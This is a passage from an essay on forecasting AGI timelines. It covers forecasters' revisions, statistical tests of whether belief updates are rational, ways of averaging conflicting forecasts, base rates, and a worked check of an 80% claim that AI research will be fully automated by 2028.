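According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's earlier revisions moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after he took account of mistakes corrected in the group's model and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down, then to 2035 because of early results from the new model. The April 2026 revision owed more to new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's faster trend and strong new models. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of what Automated Coder requires, lowering the 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

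Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. These medians should be tracked separately from those for TED-AI. Comparing Kokotajlo's January date for TED-AI with his August date for Automated Coder would give a shift of three years, although his forecast for Automated Coder moved by about two.

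In November, the group forecast a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's starting median of 2027 in January 2025.

Kokotajlo's forecasts look steadier over a longer period. His median was around 2050 in early 2020, but it stayed between 2027 and 2030 from November 2020 to January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. It later moved back four years, to 2035, which got far more attention than the earlier 29-year shift in the other direction.

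Other forecasters changed their dates at the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that Todd was the only person in its sample who moved to an earlier date across 2025, while everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz collected another round of earlier dates, including ones from Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. These forecasters may all be responding sensibly to the same news, but they may also be copying each other.

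A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now. Several moves in a row toward later dates suggest that each one was too small. Some of this drift, however, happens simply because time passes without AGI. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance in the coming year and it doesn't arrive, their new median is the old 55th percentile, which on a lopsided distribution could be a year or more later. But hardly anyone gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, so this explains little of that year's shift.

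### How much changing of minds is too much?

Economists have a test that needs no opinion about AI. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much uncertainty the forecaster gets rid of. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, they measure:

- movement, by adding up the square of every change in p
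- uncertainty, as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known

On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the probability goes from p to q. A rational forecaster can't expect to move either way, so the average of q is p. The average movement, (q − p)², is then the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), is the same. Uncertainty is zero once people know the answer, so the expected movement from the first forecast until then is p(1 − p). Over any shorter period it can't be more.

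For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

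Now take a forecaster who gives TED-AI before 2028 a 50% chance, cuts that to 20%, and then returns to 50%. Kokotajlo's path since January 2025 was probably not very different. The movement is:

(0.2 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known. This forecaster has already moved 0.18 and is still as uncertain as at the start. Learning the answer will add another 0.25, for a total of 0.43, or 1.7 times the expected amount.

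That is more than average, but even a perfectly rational forecaster will sometimes move much more than average, because good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. In an earlier version of the work, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total above 2.69, so a total that high would be strong evidence of irrationality. Their simulations suggest that the real cutoff is about 1.31. To reach it, the forecaster would have to go from 50% to 20% and back six times, not just once, and then learn the answer.

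The test also can't use a series of medians, because a date can make large moves more often than a probability, which has to stay between zero and 100%. In the August forecasts for Automated Coder, Kokotajlo put 40% of the probability into the ten months before his median, while Lifland spread 40% over almost 41 years after his. Moving a median by a year could therefore take a large change of mind where the probability is concentrated and a tiny one where it is spread out. It would help if forecasters gave, with each new median, the probability of the same event by the same date, such as Automated Coder before 2028.

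The test works better on large groups. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, their forecasts moved 20% more on average than they should have. Both overreacting to news and forgetting earlier evidence produce this pattern. Tadepalli suspects people overreacted after METR's report, and wrote that they were updating too quickly. However, the test is much worse at detecting people who update too little. A single forecaster whose predictions barely move will always pass, because a rational person might have seen no important news.

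### Few questions, and nearly the same one

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone may be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores and badly calibrated on a vague event decades away. The evidence so far supports that warning. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. So a better record on benchmarks gives little reason to prefer one person's AGI date to another's.

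The misses also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Olympiad problems, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem all depended on AI getting better at mathematics, and most of the other surprises followed from the same reasoning models. Ten results with a correlation of 0.7 give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. It is fairly safe to conclude that most forecasters missed the speed-up that began in 2024, but much less safe to conclude that they are permanently biased toward predicting slow progress, because one unexpected slowdown could make the same people look too optimistic on every question at once.

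It is harder to judge whether forecasters' ranges were too narrow than whether their forecasts erred in one direction. Todd made five formal forecasts, and three of the results fell within the stated ranges. If those ranges were supposed to contain the answer 80% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. A calibrated forecaster would have only about a 3% chance of doing as badly on twenty independent questions, which would mean eight or more misses. The AI Futures Project forecasts only a handful of closely linked milestones, and AI hasn't reached any of them yet.

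## How should the two kinds of forecast be combined?

We can't yet tell from forecasters' track records whose AGI dates to trust, so someone with two conflicting forecasts has to combine them. Suppose a trend model gives a 60% chance that AI reaches some milestone by a certain date, while a forecast based on a list of missing abilities gives 0.4%, the figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

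Averaging the two forecasts only makes sense if they are about the same event, so the examples below assume that they share a milestone and date.

### Two kinds of average

The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives (60% + 0.4%) / 2, or about 30%.

The other common method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 0.4% is odds of 1 to 249. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

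√(1.5 × 1/249) = 0.078

Odds of 0.078 to 1 are a probability of about 7%. The two methods also react very differently to changes in the lower forecast:

| Forecast from the list | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 30% | 7% |
| 0.04% | 30% | 2% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense when one of the models is roughly right and nobody knows which, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. If one model gives 60%, the other gives 0.4%, and each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of the event is the ordinary average, 50% × 60% + 50% × 0.4% = 30.2%.

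Averaging log-odds makes sense when both forecasts reflect real evidence. If two people start with the same opinion and see different evidence, the change in each person's log-odds measures how strong their evidence was. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that the average of their log-odds is what a third person would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

Neither method is right if the two people have independent evidence, because the effects of that evidence should add up. If both start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, someone with all the evidence should go down to 10%. If both start at 10% and rise to 25%, that person should go up to 50%. Trend models and lists of required abilities overlap too much to be combined this way, since both usually rely on the same AI results.

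Averaging log-odds can also give inconsistent totals when forecasts cover several years. Suppose one forecast gives 10% for 2027 and 10% for 2028, and another gives 50% and 10%. Averaging the log-odds for each year gives 25% and 10%, for a total of 35%. But averaging the log-odds of the two forecasts' totals, 20% and 60%, gives 38%. Averaging probabilities always gives the same total either way, and the AI Futures Project effectively does this when it combines its three anchors in a weighted mixture.

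### One extreme number

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a single extreme forecast can dominate their average. Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because a single moderate forecast can outweigh many extreme ones. A comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets seem well worth buying.

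Another commenter replied that in some cases the tenth person might be the only one who had looked up the answer. A forecaster can't tell from the numbers alone which case it is, and so has to ask where the extreme number came from.

A probability of 0.4% means odds of 249 to 1 against, which should require very strong evidence. This one came from multiplying ten moderate guesses, so averaging log-odds would give it far too much influence. It is better to fix the list before combining the forecasts. Updating some of its steps to 2026 raises the 0.4% to 4.9%. The two averages are then 32% and 22%, so the choice of method matters much less.

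### What research on pooling has found

Simple averages are hard to beat. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1993 verdict that they "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods". But it also cites later proofs that an average of probabilities is typically too close to 50%. For example, if five people each have a different piece of evidence and each say 70%, someone who knew all five pieces would probably be more than 70% confident.

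Forecasters can correct for this by "extremizing", which means moving the average away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) studied an average very similar to the log-odds one. When forecasters had different amounts of information, a small move away from 50% was more likely to improve the average than to worsen it.

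Averaging log-odds has also done very well on real forecasts, according to studies cited in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022). On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.138 for averaging probabilities (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than the choice of average, improving the scores to 0.116 and 0.122 respectively.

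These results apply only loosely to AI timelines. The Metaculus questions typically had dozens of forecasters, whereas a trend model and a list may come from the same person. Even different forecasters may share most of their evidence. Convergence Analysis warns that similar timelines may result from information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. If ten people all got their dates from METR's graph, there is no reason to extremize their average.

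### When the model may be useless

A model's output doesn't include the chance that the model itself is wrong. A forecaster can add it with one more average:

P = (1 − w) × P(model) + w × P(fallback)

Here w is the chance that the model is useless, and the fallback is the probability the forecaster would give without it.

The *AI 2027* forecasters made this kind of adjustment by judgment. Lifland's preferred model gave a median of December 2028 for Superhuman Coder, but his overall median was 2030. FutureSearch's median also moved later, by almost two years. Schwarz explains that it's hard to consider every factor inside a model. Lifland's caution soon looked wise, because corrections to the same model moved its median to March 2030, close to his overall forecast. The corrections are in an appendix added to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast a month after publication.

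Here is how a 30% chance that the model is useless changes a forecast with a similar median. The numbers are invented:

| By the end of | Model | Fallback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 8% | 37% |
| 2030 | 70% | 15% | 54% |
| 2035 | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| 2050 | 98% | 60% | 87% |

The median moves about a year and a half later, to mid-2030. The date by which the probability reaches 90% moves from 2035 to after 2050.

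The same formula can show how much doubt a published adjustment implies. Halstead cut the AI Futures Model's probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Both cuts would be consistent with a 20% chance that the model is useless, in which case the probabilities would be 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

Model error matters most for extreme forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the list behind the 0.4% forecast is useless, and would forecast 20% without it. The combined forecast is then 6.3%, about sixteen times the original 0.4%. To stay below 1%, the forecaster would have to be at least 97% sure that the list is sound.

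### Base rates

One possible fallback is a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much research and computation went into AI, and that nobody has yet built AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is by 2036.

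Laplace's rule of succession, counting each year as one try, gives 20%. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Those chances are too high for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore started with a much lower chance of success in the first year, 1/k. With Davidson's preferred settings, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

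m / (k − 1 + n + m)

Davidson chose a k between 100 and 1,000 by looking at other ambitious goals in science and technology. With k = 300, 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule is the same formula with k = 2.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting tries at AGI, since AI research has grown so much. Counting each 1% increase in total research as a try gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and counting each 1% increase in the largest training run gives 15%. Davidson combined these two methods with the calendar-year count, assumed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got a central estimate of 8%. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

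Davidson also tried applying base rates to a list of required abilities. If AGI needs one more ability, and researchers have failed to produce it since 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. If it needs three more, and they are independent, the chance is 0.8%. The chance would still be 0.8% if AI had already acquired 997 of 1,000 abilities, because under independence those successes don't affect the odds of acquiring the other three. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive.

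#### How much should present evidence count?

Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point and deliberately left out what AI can do. Assuming no AGI by 2025, the estimate falls to 4.6%, which gives a little under 1% for 2027 and 2028 together. Judged by that figure alone, every aggressive timeline would be very unlikely.

The evidence since then is strong enough to change this a lot. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

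new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2028) / (chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

If AGI were going to arrive by 2028, AI as capable as today's would very likely exist by now, so say the chance of seeing it is 90%. If AGI were going to take longer, AI this capable would have been surprising from the viewpoint of 2020, so say the chance is 5%. This evidence then multiplies the odds by 18, which raises a 1% probability of AGI by 2028 to 15%. If the second chance is 2% instead of 5%, the probability rises to 31%.

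A forecaster should start from the raw base rate and update it on today's evidence, not average it with forecasts that already use that evidence. The base rate also shows how strong the evidence has to be. Davidson notes that base rates are useless for predicting the release of the next iPhone if Apple has already announced the date. AI is less clear-cut because there is plenty of evidence of progress, but nobody knows what fraction of the way to AGI that progress represents.

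### Checking an 80% forecast

Suppose someone says, "There is an 80% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028." This claim is invented, but similar to real ones. The probabilities below are rough judgments, and readers can substitute their own.

For this milestone, AI research counts as "fully automated" if a leading AI company could send all its researchers and engineers home for three months without slowing that research by more than 10%. AI writing all the code would not be enough. An outside team with inside access, like METR's at Anthropic, would decide whether the milestone had been reached. It is harder to reach than Superhuman AI Researcher, which only compares AI working alone with people who have no AI.

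**The trend.** In October 2026 the best 80% time horizon was probably about eight hours on METR's tasks. Naam's comparison implies only about 12 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI. The target is one work-month at 80% success, either on METR's tasks or on a company's own work. The slopes are the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run one of about seven months from METR (2026):

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
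|---|---|---|
| One work-month on METR's tasks | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| One work-month of a company's own work | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Only one of these dates is before the deadline. If each date has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 18 months, the chances of meeting the deadline are 72% and 40% in the top row, and 32% and 1% in the bottom row. The faster slope gets 70% of the weight because it fits the last two years much better, and the two targets get equal weight. The weighted average is 43%.

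**The list.** A company would need several things that the horizon doesn't measure. Each probability assumes that the horizon reaches its target in time and that AI meets the requirements above it:

| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Choosing good research questions and recognizing good results | 60% |
| Handling vague assignments that no program can score | 70% |
| Learning on the job | 80% |
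| Having enough chips | 90% |
| Doing the last few percent of research tasks | 70% |

The 60% for research judgment allows for two more years of progress. A much higher figure would be hard to defend, because in November Kinniment and colleagues found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful. Multiplying all five probabilities gives 21%, and multiplying that by the trend's 43% gives 9%.

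Two of these requirements are already in the trend estimate, so combining the forecasts would count them twice. Choosing between METR's tasks and real work mostly means judging whether AI can handle vague assignments, and extending the trend assumes that companies will keep getting more chips. Without those two rows, the product of the remaining rows is 34%, and the list's forecast rises from 9% to 14%.

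The person who said 80% may have double-counted in the other direction, by halving the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8 because METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. With the shorter doubling time, AI would reach a work-month on METR's tasks in June 2027. But the 3.6 months comes from a period when AI was already helping researchers, so halving it would count much of the same speed-up twice.

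The trend extrapolation's 43% is right if the remaining abilities arrive along with longer horizons or turn out to be unnecessary, and the ability list's 14% is right if they are separate obstacles. Nobody knows which is true, so the combined forecast should be the average of the two probabilities, 28%. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 26%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

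The next adjustment is for the chance that this whole approach is useless. If that chance is 20%, and the fallback is the 15% estimate from the base rate and present evidence, the combined probability is 26%. A 15% chance of a slowdown long enough to miss the deadline lowers this to 22%.

Mowshowitz writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people) may be less than a year away. Someone convinced by this might raise the trend's 43% to 85%. The same steps would then give 41%, about half the original claim.

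No trend could justify 80% here. Even if the trend and the list both gave 100%, allowing for the risks of a useless model and a slowdown would lower the result to 71%. Anyone defending 80% would have to argue that one of those risks is much smaller.

### What could change the answer by June 2027?

An observation is useful if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. By that standard, METR's next record time horizon won't help much. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in October, it should be about 187 hours by June on the faster slope and 88 hours on the slower one. These forecasts differ by roughly one doubling, but METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three doublings wide.

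METR's test of research judgment would help more. Suppose METR repeats the test by asking new models to design evaluations, and its staff find at least a quarter of the designs useful. Suppose also that this result has a 60% chance if AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the result would triple the odds of full automation by then and raise the forecast from 22% to 46%. If METR runs the test and fewer than a quarter of the designs are useful, the forecast should drop to 12%.

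OpenAI could provide the other observation by testing its newest agents on the kinds of four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers delegated in October, when agents finished 35% without help. By May the rate should be about 57% if the in-house horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 46% if it doubles every seven months. OpenAI would need a few hundred tasks to tell these two rates apart reliably. If the rate has a 60% chance of exceeding 55% when the claim is true and a 35% chance when it's false, a result above 55% would raise the forecast to 32%, and a lower one would reduce it to 15%.

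Good results on both tests would raise the forecast to 59% if they were independent evidence. They aren't fully independent, because one strong new model could do well on both, so about 50% would be more reasonable.

The results could still be hard to judge. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisited ten predictions five months before they were due, including one that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Cotra at first thought AI had clearly proved this wrong, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous. The word "useful" could cause the same problem in METR's test. METR could avoid it by mixing the AI's designs with designs by people, hiding who wrote each one, and asking its staff which they would spend a week building.
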